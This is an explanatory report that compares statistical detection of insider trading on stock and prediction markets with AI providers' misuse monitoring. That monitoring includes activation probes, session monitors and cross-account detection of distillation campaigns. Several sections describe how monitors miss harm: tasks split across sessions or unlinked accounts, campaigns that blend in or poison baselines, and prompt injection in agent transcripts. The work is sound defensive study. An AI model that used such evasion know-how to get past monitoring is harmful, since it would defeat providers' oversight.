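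The method is also less powerful in real time. Allowing the information in trades to vary raised the share of five-minute price changes that the model explained from 0.26% to 1.18%. However, the estimate for each trade used the price change immediately after it, which is part of what the model was supposed to explain. When Yueshen and Zhang used only earlier data, the improvement was still statistically significant but smaller.

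The draft also gives some support to VPIN's originators on which traders are informed. By its measure, the trader who had placed the limit order was the better informed side in about 14% of trades. That share fell below 10% on the day after an earnings announcement, which suggests that informed traders became less patient when others would soon understand the same news.

### The volume test

PIN and VPIN both became less convincing when they were compared with simpler measures. Anyone who proposes an indicator of hidden purpose should therefore show that it works better than volume alone. The same applies to alerts for AI systems, where busy accounts are easy to find and most are innocent.

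Suppose a provider knows of 100 accounts that are misusing its model, among a million in total. A new indicator flags 1,000 accounts and catches 40 of the 100. If the 1,000 busiest accounts include 38 of those 40, the indicator adds little to a simple count of requests. If they include only ten, the indicator catches 30 misusers that a request count would miss. Both lists must be the same length, because either method could catch more misusers by flagging more accounts.

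The provider can also compare accounts with similar volumes to see whether the indicator still separates misuse from ordinary use. Another check is to shuffle the data. Andersen and Bondarenko replaced the purchase and sale labels with random ones but kept the trading volume the same. A provider could similarly swap the contents of requests between accounts while keeping the number and timing of each account's requests. If the scores barely change, the contents contribute almost nothing to the indicator.

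Volume alone may be too weak a benchmark. The VPIN dispute was also about recent volatility, and an AI provider would need to add time of day and each account's past variability to the benchmark. Otherwise, an indicator could outperform volume only by detecting that an account is erratic.

One objection is that hidden information may cause heavy trading, so controlling for volume removes part of the real signal. Andersen and Bondarenko accept that this can happen. The same problem is probably common in AI traffic, since someone copying a model's answers on a large scale has to send many requests. An indicator that fails the volume test may therefore still catch real misuse. But the provider could catch the same misuse by counting requests, which is cheaper and easier to explain to a customer it has suspended by mistake.

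## What happens when a sudden bet before an event is read as inside knowledge?

On a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen, often by a certain date. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 17 cents implies a probability of about 17%. Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets, records every trade on a public blockchain under the address of the wallet, or account, that made it. Analysts can therefore follow one trader's bets, which they can't do with PIN or VPIN, although they rarely know the trader's name.

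In the hours before the United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026, six newly created wallets bet that a strike would come by that date. They paid as little as 10 cents per contract and made about $1.2 million. Mitts and Ofir (2026) report in *From Iran to Taylor Swift* that one account placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, at an implied probability of 17%, and made about $553,000.

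Analysts look for this pattern, in which a new wallet places a large bet on one side and an announcement follows within hours. But many other people were also betting. According to Quartz, people traded more than $529 million on contracts about the timing of the strikes and the fate of Iran's supreme leader. The New World counted over 150 accounts that bet at least $1,000 on an attack the day before it happened.

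### How much of the news was already in the price?

Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, proposes an information leakage score for a whole market:

score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final price − opening price)

If a contract opens at 20 cents, reaches 60 cents before the news and then pays $1, the score is 0.5, because half of the price change came before the news.

The score can mislead when a contract opens close to its final price. A contract on whether a politician's name would appear in the Epstein files opened at 94 cents and rose to 99.6 before the assumed time of the news. It scored 0.93, although the price had moved by less than six cents. Nechepurenko therefore excludes markets that open below 10 cents or above 90.

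Timing is a harder problem. A pilot study of 725 political, corporate and regulatory markets used the price 24 hours before formal settlement as a substitute for the price before the news. Nechepurenko expected less inside knowledge in a control group of 683 markets, mostly on sports and on counts such as the number of someone's tweets, but positive scores were more common there. The substitute price was probably taken too late, because political news is often public long before a market settles.

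Most documented cases of suspected insider betting involve contracts with a deadline, so Nechepurenko adapted the score to use the price one minute before the event became public. Nechepurenko's *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) applies it to a contract on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April. The price rose from 25 cents at opening to 33.5 cents just before the event, for a score of 0.113. Using the price an hour before settlement instead gives −0.331, because by then most bettors had decided that the event did not meet the contract's terms. The price did not move in the last two hours before the event, so there was no final burst.

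A larger test, Nechepurenko's *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), began with 12,708 markets. Only 88 could be scored, and only 12 of those scores stayed reasonably stable when the reference time moved by a few hours. The median of the 88 was −0.42, partly because the price of a deadline contract falls as days pass without the event. Correcting for this raised the median to −0.21. Of 32 markets linked to documented suspicions, only one had a score. That market, on American approval of Bitcoin funds, scored 0.012, meaning that only about 1% of the price change came before the news.

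Even a well-measured score would be of little use for detecting small bets. The Venezuela contracts discussed below traded about $89 million in total, and an insider who stakes $34,000 in markets of that size may barely affect the price. A high score doesn't identify anyone either, since public rumours can move prices as well as inside information can.

### Screening individual bets

Mitts and Ofir score each wallet separately in each market where it trades, because an insider may know about one event and nothing else. They combine five signals: the bet's size compared with other people's bets, its size compared with the trader's own past bets, its profit, how soon before the event it was placed, and how consistently the trader bet on one side.

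Mitts and Ofir applied this screen to more than 93,000 markets and nearly 50,000 wallets from February 2024 to February 2026. It flagged 210,718 combinations of wallet and market. The flagged bets won 69.9% of the time, more than 60 standard deviations above the rate expected by chance, based on a permutation test that shuffles the data. They estimate the anomalous profit at $143 million and consider this a lower bound, because the screen excludes positions below $500 and misses people who deliberately keep their bets small.

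The average flagged wallet doesn't look much like the Iran case. It had more than four flags, with an average of about $680 of anomalous profit per flag. Many of the flagged traders may simply be active and good at betting. In Columbia Law School's interview *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts says that many cases of informed trading concern elections, and that some traders built detailed county-by-county models of the 2024 presidential race. Mitts also stresses that the method is only a statistical screen and does not show that anyone obtained information improperly.

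The high win rate also comes partly from the method. Profit is one of the five signals, so the screen will select winners even if nobody has inside knowledge. The permutation test corrects for this only if the shuffled data go through the same selection. A 70% win rate also doesn't mean much without the prices, since someone who always buys at 70 cents should win about 70% of the time.

### A trader's whole record

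Another approach ignores timing and tests whether a trader is consistently right. Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Market Accuracy*, studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. As Nechepurenko (2026) explains in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, Gómez-Cram and colleagues keep the events, sizes, prices and times of an account's trades, but randomly choose for each event whether the account bought or sold. They repeat this 10,000 times and call the account a skilled winner if fewer than 5% of the simulations do as well as it did.

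This test can't show that a single bet was well informed. A bet on one event can go only two ways, so about half of the simulations reproduce the real result. Even a trader who has never lost needs five events to pass, because the chance of guessing the right side five times in a row is one in 32, or about 3%. The main analysis includes only accounts that traded in at least ten events.

The researchers classified 3.14% of accounts as skilled winners. That share is weak evidence of skill by itself, since up to 5% of traders with no skill would pass the test. The evidence is better from a second test of the same accounts, on events left out of the first. Of the accounts that passed the first time, 44% passed again, far more than luck would produce. Still, an account can be right repeatedly without inside knowledge. About 42% of the markets are on sports, where someone who reacts quickly to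 news of injuries could pass the test honestly.

Gómez-Cram and colleagues used a separate rule to find people who bet only once. It flags an account that opened within seven days before an event, bet on nothing else, stopped trading once the event was settled, and had at least $1,000 each in trading volume and profit. The rule flagged 1,950 accounts, with a median profit of $2,758. crypto.news reports that these accounts moved prices seven to twelve times as much per dollar as skilled traders did.

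The direction of the flagged accounts' bets strongly predicted how events turned out, but the rule had already excluded everyone who lost. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of the 1,950 accounts had inside knowledge. Nechepurenko points out that the rule would also catch newcomers attracted by a big news story and people who open a new account for each bet to protect their privacy.

Repeated well-timed bursts from one account are stronger evidence of inside knowledge than a single burst. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an insider, and a well-timed winning burst is ten times as likely from an insider as from anyone else. The probability that the account belongs to an insider is 1% after one burst, 9% after a second and 50% after a third, provided that the bursts are independent. If an insider opens a new wallet for each secret, the probability for each wallet stays at 1%.

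### Do the methods agree?

Very few cases allow a comparison. When Nechepurenko compared the methods in spring 2026, neither of the other two teams had released its list of flagged accounts. The best-documented case is the betting before American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026.

| Method | What it scores | Result for the Maduro bets |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage score | One market | Not calculated |
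| Mitts and Ofir's screen | One wallet in one market | One account described, full list unpublished |
| One-event rule | One account | Three accounts flagged |
| Skill test | An account's whole record | The same three classed as lucky winners |

The last two results are compatible because one win, however suspicious its timing, is too little evidence of lasting skill. But Gómez-Cram and colleagues used the Maduro bets to motivate the one-event rule before they applied it more widely, so its success with those three accounts is not an independent test. Nobody yet knows how often the methods would agree on cases their designers had not already heard of.

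### The case against Gannon Van Dyke

On 23 April 2026, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Gannon Van Dyke, an army master sergeant who they say helped plan and carry out the raid on Maduro. They allege that he used classified information to make about $409,881 from thirteen Polymarket trades between 27 December and 2 January. One of the three flagged accounts opened on 27 December and made $409,882. Nechepurenko notes the match, but nobody has published proof that the account was his.

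If the allegations are true, the trades extended over as much as a week, so a detector that examined only the final hours would have missed some of them. The stock-market insiders in Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's sample traded over a similar period, with a median of eight days between their first and last trades.

Mitts told Columbia Law School that Van Dyke had used a personal email address and was therefore very easy to trace. This explains how investigators could identify who made the trades, but not what first drew their attention to the trades. Mitts calls the case an exception, because Polymarket also allows completely anonymous trading.

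Fisher (2026), in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet on Maduro was insider trading*, reports that Van Dyke faces charges of insider trading, theft of classified information, and commodities and wire fraud. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission has also brought a civil case. His lawyers argue that he was gambling, that the contracts were not swaps, a type of financial contract covered by commodities law, and that the alleged fraud had no victim. Prosecutors opposed the motion to dismiss. At a hearing in October, Judge Margaret Garnett appeared sceptical of the defence and described the core of the accusation as a government official's use of confidential or classified information.

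*Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that whether the contracts were swaps remains to be decided at the trial, which was due to open in New York on 7 December. Even a conviction would reveal little about how accurate the detection methods are. It would confirm at most one of 1,950 flags, and prosecutors would have to prove what Van Dyke knew with evidence other than the timing of his bets.

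### Short selling before 7 October 2023

An earlier dispute, over trading before the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, had no named suspect. That December, Robert Jackson, a former SEC commissioner, and Joshua Mitts published *Trading on Terror?*. They studied short selling, in which a trader borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. On 2 October, short selling in the main American-listed fund that holds Israeli shares jumped far above its level during the 2014 Gaza war and the COVID-19 pandemic. Jackson and Mitts also reported more short selling of dozens of companies in Tel Aviv, and concluded that some traders had probably known of the attack in advance.

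The paper calculated that short sellers had earned 3.2 billion shekels on 4.43 million additional shares of one company, Bank Leumi. That implied a gain of more than 700 shekels per share on a stock that cost around 30. The Tel Aviv Stock Exchange called the paper inaccurate and said it had misread the currency. The exchange quotes prices in agorot, which are hundredths of a shekel, so the profit was about 32 million shekels. The Israel Securities Authority, the market regulator, said it had found no evidence of trading on advance knowledge of the attack.

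Jackson and Mitts corrected the figure but stood by their main conclusion. The currency error did not affect their strongest evidence, the data on the American fund. But daily short-selling figures in the United States include sales by dealers who briefly sell shares they do not own to fill a customer's purchase, so a spike in the fund's figures can result from someone buying.

The paper also found a similar spike in early April 2023, when Hamas had reportedly considered attacking. Jackson and Mitts took this as further evidence of informed trading. But no attack took place in April, so the spike could also show that large bursts in this fund occur without one. To choose between these readings, a researcher would need to list every comparable burst over many years and count how many preceded bad news for Israel.

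### Why searching backwards finds too much

An investigator who starts with an event and then looks for a burst usually has many places to look. Jackson and Mitts examined a fund, individual companies in two countries, and options. They reported no overall increase in short selling of Israeli companies on American exchanges. The threshold for treating a burst as unusual should rise with the number of places examined, just as it should with the number of time windows searched.

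Investigations that start from an event also miss the bursts of betting on events that never happened. Suppose groups of new wallets bet on 20 different rumoured attacks in a year, each time at 17 cents, and none of the bettors has inside knowledge. If the prices are fair and the events are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one group wins. Journalists will write about the winners and probably never hear of the other groups. The 150 accounts that bet on a strike on Iran would have attracted little interest if the strike had not happened.

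A fairer method is to define a suspicious burst in advance, without using profit, and apply that definition to every market, including those where the event never happened. The price of a bet in a prediction market implies how often it should win, so if 1,000 such bets cost an average of 20 cents, about 200 should succeed by chance. If 260 succeed, that is 4.7 standard deviations above the expected number, assuming again that the bets are independent and all cost about the same. Bets on the same event win or lose together, so a real test would have to count events instead of wallets.

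Choosing the markets in advance would also help. Only 11% of Polymarket's larger markets belong to the military, corporate and regulatory categories where Nechepurenko considers inside knowledge most plausible. If false flags are spread evenly over all markets, examining only those categories would remove 89% of them.

AI providers face the same temptation after an incident. Suppose a customer's systems are attacked, and the provider checks the past week's activity of 1,000 accounts that might have been involved. It uses the earlier busiest-day threshold of 3.69, which an innocent account exceeds on about one day in 9,000. Even if all 1,000 accounts are innocent, there is a 54% chance that at least one exceeded the threshold that week, and heavy tails would make that chance higher. Such a burst is a reasonable place to begin an investigation, but it is not enough evidence to blame the account.

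## What have experiments on AI traffic detected, and over what span of time?

Analysts of prediction markets must infer what a trader knew from the size and timing of bets, but an AI provider can also examine what an account asked for. Researchers have recently tested detectors that use this content over spans from ten tokens to a week of traffic. They all had to decide how much of the record to combine into one score, though few describe their work as a choice between bursts and aggregate statistics.

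### A harmful request in a very long prompt

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, and running one takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of having a language model read the prompt. The probe scores every token, and its designers have to choose how to combine those scores into one for the whole prompt.

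The simplest method is to average the scores of all the tokens. A probe that did this missed 14% of attacks in prompts of fewer than 10,000 tokens. It missed 99% in prompts close to the model's limit of about a million tokens, which combined a harmful request with whole repositories of ordinary code. Suppose a harmful request is 100 tokens long and each of its tokens scores 5 points above normal. It raises the average of a 1,000-token prompt by half a point, but the average of a 900,000-token prompt by less than a thousandth of a point.

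The probe that the researchers selected calculates a weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest.

| How the probe combines scores | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average with learned weights | 88% | 0% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3% | 1.2% |
| Highest single tokens (worst version) | 0% | 82% |

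The last row probably illustrates the problem with searching many windows. A prompt of 900,000 tokens has 900 times as many places for a false peak as one of 1,000 tokens, and the researchers had set every threshold on short prompts. Other probes that used the highest-scoring single tokens flagged as few as 2% of harmless long prompts, so searching for peaks can work if ordinary text rarely produces high ones.

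Averaging can also work. The probe with learned weights missed only 1.3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts when the researchers trained it on long prompts instead of short ones, apparently because it had learned which tokens to ignore. This training took 22 times as much compute, so they preferred the ten-token window.

These probes examine the user's messages but not the model's answers. The ten-token probe also missed 26% of conversations in which a harmful purpose emerged gradually over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, missed 14%, but it flagged 20% of the harmless conversations about security, compared with 11% for the probe. The results helped Google deploy probes in Gemini.

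### The harmful step in an agent's session

Alfano and colleagues built a classifier, the Iris Cyber Probe, that monitors a whole session and is meant to locate the harmful part. For each token, it takes 5,120 numbers from one layer of Reflection AI's model Beam and compresses them to 64. It uses these to update a memory of 128 numbers, from which it calculates a harm score between 0 and 1. A command to delete files can therefore receive a different score after a request to sabotage a company than after a request to clean up a test server. If the model refuses a harmful request, the score should fall again.

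To train the probe, the researchers had a language model divide about 52,000 conversations into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation. The model then labelled more than a million chunks as harmful or harmless. As reported earlier, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and a text monitor caught 72.7%. Among sessions with at least one harmful chunk, the probe caught 94.1% and the text monitor 92.6%. At this setting, the probe would add little for a provider that reviews accounts after a session ends, but a lot for one that wants to interrupt the harmful step.

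Both results used thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. With a limit of 1%, the probe caught 65.0% of harmful chunks and the text monitor caught 27.7%. The probe caught 80.2% of harmful sessions and the text monitor caught 64.9%, so the probe's advantage in finding sessions depends on how many false alarms the provider will accept.

The 5% limit applies to sessions, not chunks. The probe flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks, most of them in sessions that also contained harmful ones. When the researchers read some of these supposed false alarms, many seemed harmful, so the labels may be wrong. They also left out chunks that the labelling model was unsure about, which probably made the test easier.

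In 28% of harmful sessions, the first alarm came after the first harmful chunk, and in another 6% no alarm came. The first alarm came during the first harmful chunk in 56% of harmful sessions and before it in 10%.

In a separate set of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% at the 5% setting, while the text monitor flagged 0.03%. Suppose a provider handles a million sessions, of which 100 are harmful. The probe would flag about 94 harmful sessions and 5,600 harmless ones, so about one flag in 60 would be correct. At the 1% setting, it would flag about 80 harmful sessions and 900 harmless ones, or one correct flag in 12. (The second estimate rests on only three flagged sessions.)

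The probe's memory of the session mainly helped it locate harm. A probe without memory caught 83.3% of harmful chunks at the 5% setting, about ten points fewer, and 92.7% of harmful sessions, one or two points fewer. The choice of training labels also mainly affected how well probes located harm. The researchers compared matched probes trained with one label per chunk or one per session, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Session labels raised the score for recognising harmful sessions from 0.947 to 0.958 but lowered the score for locating harmful requests from 0.900 to 0.641. A provider that records only which accounts it banned will therefore have poor data for training a detector to stop a harmful act in progress.

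### What a longer history adds

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested how much of a conversation a monitor should read. They used about 6,200 artificial transcripts of agents at work. In some, the user divided a harmful task into requests that each looked harmless on its own. In others, the user was innocent, but an email or web page the agent read contained a malicious instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection.

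In the study, an alarm counts as timely if it falls within the harm window, which starts when the agent first commits to a harmful act and ends when it carries out the overall goal. The table gives results for one monitoring model, with thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts. The last column is the probability that a harmful transcript scores higher than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

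| What the monitor reads and judges | Divided tasks caught | Caught inside the harm window | Prompt injection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message, the agent's action | 78% | 33% | 0.92 |
| Full history, the content of the tasks | 96% | 17% | 0.52 |
| Full history, the agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 0.985 |

Reading the full history increased the detection rate for divided tasks by 16 to 18 percentage points. For prompt injection, history helped only a monitor that judged the agent's action. The harmless transcripts also contained malicious instructions, which the agent refused to follow. A monitor that judged the conversation's content therefore had much the same text to judge in harmful and harmless transcripts, and could not tell them apart.

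The monitors that read the full history often raised the alarm too early. Many early alarms were for preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and in one of the 21 that the researchers inspected, nothing harmful had yet appeared. A provider may welcome an early alarm if the user is an attacker, but it would be acting on weaker evidence, and some of the people it interrupts would never have gone further. Even among monitors that judged the agent's action, most wrongly flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

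These results probably overstate how well the monitors would work in practice. A single model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the results of their tool calls. The researchers also chose the thresholds for the timing results on the same transcripts they used for testing. Choosing them on separate transcripts lowered the share caught inside the window by about 12 percentage points on average. And few providers could investigate 10% of their harmless traffic.

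A longer record of one conversation helps a monitor less when the rest of the task is in other sessions. Brown and colleagues spent two months attacking their own monitor, which groups similar requests from different users. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate stopped rising after the first few thousand tokens.

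In their simulated traffic, which had 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the grouping monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns, while a monitor that examined each conversation separately caught 55%. Both flagged 1.47% of harmless conversations. The researchers report that the grouping monitor's advantage narrows as ordinary traffic grows very large, and a real provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

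Sessions are easiest to combine when they belong to one account. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tests a defence that relies on linking an attacker's activity to a stable account, and suggests that providers make disposable accounts harder to get. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), Sun, Zhao and colleagues report that when a provider cannot link accounts, what it can detect depends on how ordinary users' requests are grouped. They tested ten policies, and each one either failed to stop attacks or blocked too many innocent requests.

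### A week of requests from unlinked accounts

The longest span in these experiments is a week. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies distillation campaigns whose accounts a provider cannot link through payment or network data. The ordinary traffic came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar treated each scrambled network address as an account and added 50 coordinated accounts. Together these sent about 1,640 requests a week, or about 33 each, which is typical of an ordinary account in the data.

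Khilar designed the monitor using about a million user messages from April 2023 to April 2024, then fixed every setting and ran it once on 17 later weeks not used in the design. This test is stricter than those in most studies of AI monitoring. Khilar also wrote down predictions before each experiment and published all 184, including the 74 that failed.

The monitor first converts each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that requests on similar topics have similar numbers. It summarises each account's requests in a topic profile, then subtracts a profile of what users in general had asked about over the previous four weeks. The result shows how the account's requests differ from the norm, for example by being about algebra more often than most people's.

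Next, the monitor looks for a group of accounts whose departures point in the same direction. The most reliable version ignores how far each account departs, so one student who asks only about chemistry cannot dominate the result. The monitor then gives the group a high score if the group's requests concentrate on a broad topic without being near-copies of one another. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than about 99% of the scores from past weeks.

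Tests of single accounts caught the campaigns in at most 1% of weeks. In the 17 later weeks, three versions of the group test caught campaigns made from a public set of maths problems 86%, 97% and 100% of the time. Their false-alarm rates were 1.8% to 1.9%, about twice the target. Results were worse for other subjects. In the earlier weeks, the version that later scored 86% caught 93% of maths campaigns but only 62% of campaigns made from coding problems.

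An alarm in the earlier weeks also gave investigators a group of accounts to examine first. At least 94% of the accounts in that group belonged to the campaign, but the group contained only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts.

The false-alarm rate is less certain than the number of samples suggests, because Khilar tested many samples of accounts from each week and samples from the same week resemble one another. Khilar calculates that even with no false alarms in 24 weeks, the true rate could be as high as 12%. The baseline also went out of date quickly. When Khilar set thresholds once, using early weeks, they gave false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of 1%.

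Some campaigns blended in with ordinary use, and others contaminated the baseline. Both tactics greatly reduced detection, in some cases to almost nothing. But blending in also made a campaign less useful for training a model. Khilar trained a small model on the answers that each campaign would have collected. Campaigns that blended in well enough to escape every detector improved the model's maths at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did. This estimate comes from one small model, one maths test and two training runs.

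### The limit set by ordinary users' coordination

A monitor that looks for groups will always find some, because ordinary users coordinate too. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company may run one script from several accounts. To be detected, a campaign has to stand out more than every innocent group active that week, a limit Khilar calls the benign-coordination barrier.

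A short proof shows how strict this limit can be. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, some innocent group sends requests with exactly the same statistical pattern as a campaign. For any test based only on the requests, with a false-alarm rate of α per week,

power ≤ α/π

A week with the campaign looks just like a week with the innocent group, so the test must be equally likely to raise an alarm in either. If such a group appears in one week out of five and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the test can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time. Better statistics cannot raise this limit, but the provider can raise it with evidence from outside the requests, such as a shared payment card.

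Ordinary coordination also changes over time. Khilar compared real weeks with weeks in which the requests had been shuffled among accounts, and the measure of coordination was 1.14 times its shuffled value in the earlier period and 2.22 times in the later one. A detector that works in one period may fail in another, so a provider would have to keep measuring coordination in its own traffic.

Legitimate model testing caused the clearest false alarms. Companies and researchers often evaluate a model by sending it every question in a published test. Khilar simulated this with groups of three or ten accounts and a public maths test. One version of the monitor raised the alarm in 79% to 80% of the earlier weeks and 87% to 88% of the later ones, about as often as it did for distillation. The false-alarm rate of about 2% excludes these simulated tests, so a provider with many such customers would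 see more false alarms.

Khilar designed the score to recognise the machine-written questions typical of distillation, but it caught 94% of campaigns that used human-written questions and only 79% of those that used machine-written ones. The score detects groups of accounts that concentrate on an unusual topic, whatever their reason, so an investigator would still have to find out whether the accounts belonged to a rival laboratory or to a customer choosing which model to buy.

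### When the campaign is a small share of traffic

In Khilar's main tests, the 50 coordinated accounts made up between 14% and 50% of accounts. They would make up 0.05% of 100,000 accounts. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no version of the detection method that caught coordination reliably without frequent false alarms. Even the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's distillation case would be 2.4% of a million accounts.

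If a provider divided a million accounts into 4,000 samples of 250 to try to raise the campaign's share, a 2% false-alarm rate would produce 80 false alarms a week. The division would also scatter the campaign's accounts among the samples. When Khilar divided a population so that each sample contained one coordinated account, every detector failed in all 352 tests.

The evidence remained in larger populations, though. Khilar combined accounts from different weeks into populations of up to 10,000 and scored the campaign's own accounts directly. Their score was above the threshold at every population size. The detector failed because it selected other groups. Similarly, higher criticism can show that a population contains misusers without identifying them.

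A provider that already knows some of the accounts can avoid much of this search. In populations of 2,500 to 10,000, Khilar started with 30% of a campaign's accounts and added the 50 that deviated from the norm in the most similar ways. This recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign. These figures are probably too high, because the test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and used thresholds that a provider could not set in practice. Even so, the method looks more useful for extending an investigation that began with payment data or a tip than for finding a campaign without any leads.

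### Span, unit and volume

In most of these experiments, monitoring worked best over a span about as long as the harmful activity, which is consistent with the statistics of scan windows. A ten-token span worked better than the whole prompt for finding a short request in a long document. For stopping an agent, it worked best to judge each chunk with some memory of the session. The monitor needed the full history to detect a task that a user had divided within one session, and groups of related requests to detect one that an attacker had divided among accounts.

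Khilar's results suggest that distillation is easier to detect across a group of accounts than in a single account. All the tests used weekly windows, so they don't show whether a day or a month would work better. The sequential tests described earlier can combine evidence from successive weeks, and a version with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm typically detected the maths campaigns in the third week.

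All of these experiments relied heavily on content. The probes used activations produced by the text, and the other monitors used the text itself or compared the topics of requests. None of the main results depends on an account sending more requests than usual. Khilar deliberately matched the coordinated accounts to ordinary volume, so the failure of single-account tests does not show that volume is useless against a campaign that does not hide it.

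Request volume was somewhat useful once Khilar sorted it by content. One of the simpler detectors counted the requests on each topic across all accounts and compared the counts with those from the previous eight weeks. Over the 17 later weeks, it caught 61% of the maths campaigns with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. In larger groups of 260 to 469 accounts, it caught 84%, but its false-alarm rate rose to 11.3%. The most reliable group test caught every maths campaign in those larger groups, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

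## What did documented misuse campaigns look like over time?

Khilar tested simulated campaigns one week at a time. The real campaigns that AI companies have described lasted from a few days to several months, and some attacks within them took only hours. Threat reports seldom include daily request counts, but several give enough totals, dates and numbers of accounts to roughly reconstruct the activity over time. A case counts as a burst below if nearly all its known activity fell within a few days, and as sustained if it lasted longer without one dominant peak. Mixed cases combine short bursts with a longer operation.

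### Distillation campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes the largest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The operators made more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

Averaged over the 92 days of those three months, the campaign's 151 million exchanges came to about 1.6 million a day, and the peak of 3 million was about 1.8 times that mean. By comparison, an office that uses a model evenly on weekdays and never at weekends has a busiest day 1.4 times its mean. If the campaign ran for only part of the period, its mean was higher and the peak stood out even less. It must have lasted at least 50 days, because 151 million exchanges would take that long even at the peak rate. The campaign was sustained,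 and a search for bursts in its daily totals would have found little after the traffic first appeared.

At the peak, each account averaged at most 860 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds. A legitimate customer's programming agent could reach that rate by calling the model at every step, though nobody types questions that fast all day. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to another pool. Thousands of accounts would have stopped sending requests while others became busy, even if the campaign's total traffic hardly changed.

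Anthropic's figures also give daily rates for four other campaigns.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Days recorded | Average per day | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | 92 | 1.6 million | Up to 860 at the peak |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 | 860,000 | Accounts not given |
| Zhipu's extraction of reasoning | 770,609 | 10 | 77,000 | 280 |
| Moonshot's relay | Almost 300,000 | 10 | 30,000 | 6 |
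| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 13 |

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers while they believed they were using Kimi. It kept at least some of the exchanges as training material. Moonshot spread the requests over 5,380 accounts, so each sent about 39 a week on average, compared with about 33 for an ordinary account in Khilar's data. Because real customers wrote the requests, the topics and times of day probably looked ordinary too.

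The accounts may have been busier than this average because they belonged to a proxy service, which resells access to models in places where the provider doesn't offer it, and such services have other customers. In February, Anthropic described one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. The relay was also a small part of Moonshot's activity. Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot from May to July, or about 250,000 a day.

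Traffic from Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, was closer to a burst. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to the company in ten days of June, and over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July. If the longer period includes the shorter one, the rate fell from about 300,000 exchanges a day to about 60,000 in the remaining seven days. Some of this traffic came from an effort to extract Claude's reasoning, in which Zhipu rotated through 273 accounts. Each account averaged about 2,800 exchanges, probably most of them during its turn in the rotation.

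The number of days in the table is the period Anthropic measured, which may be much shorter than the campaign. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) traces DeepSeek's campaigns back to at least 2024. It also describes how Chinese companies spread their requests over several providers and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Each provider then sees only part of the campaign, and a ban by one could cause a sudden rise in traffic at another.

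Other providers have published less about timing. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign to extract its models' reasoning and dates the earliest activity to the first week of July 2026. OpenAI announced on 30 September that it had disrupted the campaign, so the known activity lasted at most about 13 weeks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a similar campaign against Gemini with more than 100,000 prompts but gives no duration, so the prompts could have arrived in one afternoon or at about 550 a day for six months.

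### Changes that leave the total alone

The timing of requests can be informative even when their number stays the same. MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, had over 13 million exchanges with Claude in the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

MiniMax's total number of requests might have looked normal that day, even though the new model's share rose from zero to nearly half. Honest customers also try new models on release day, so a fast switch is weak evidence by itself. It would be stronger evidence if hundreds of supposedly unrelated accounts moved the same share of their requests in the same hour. Anthropic doesn't report using the switch to find the campaign, though it did check the campaign's timing against MiniMax's public product plans.

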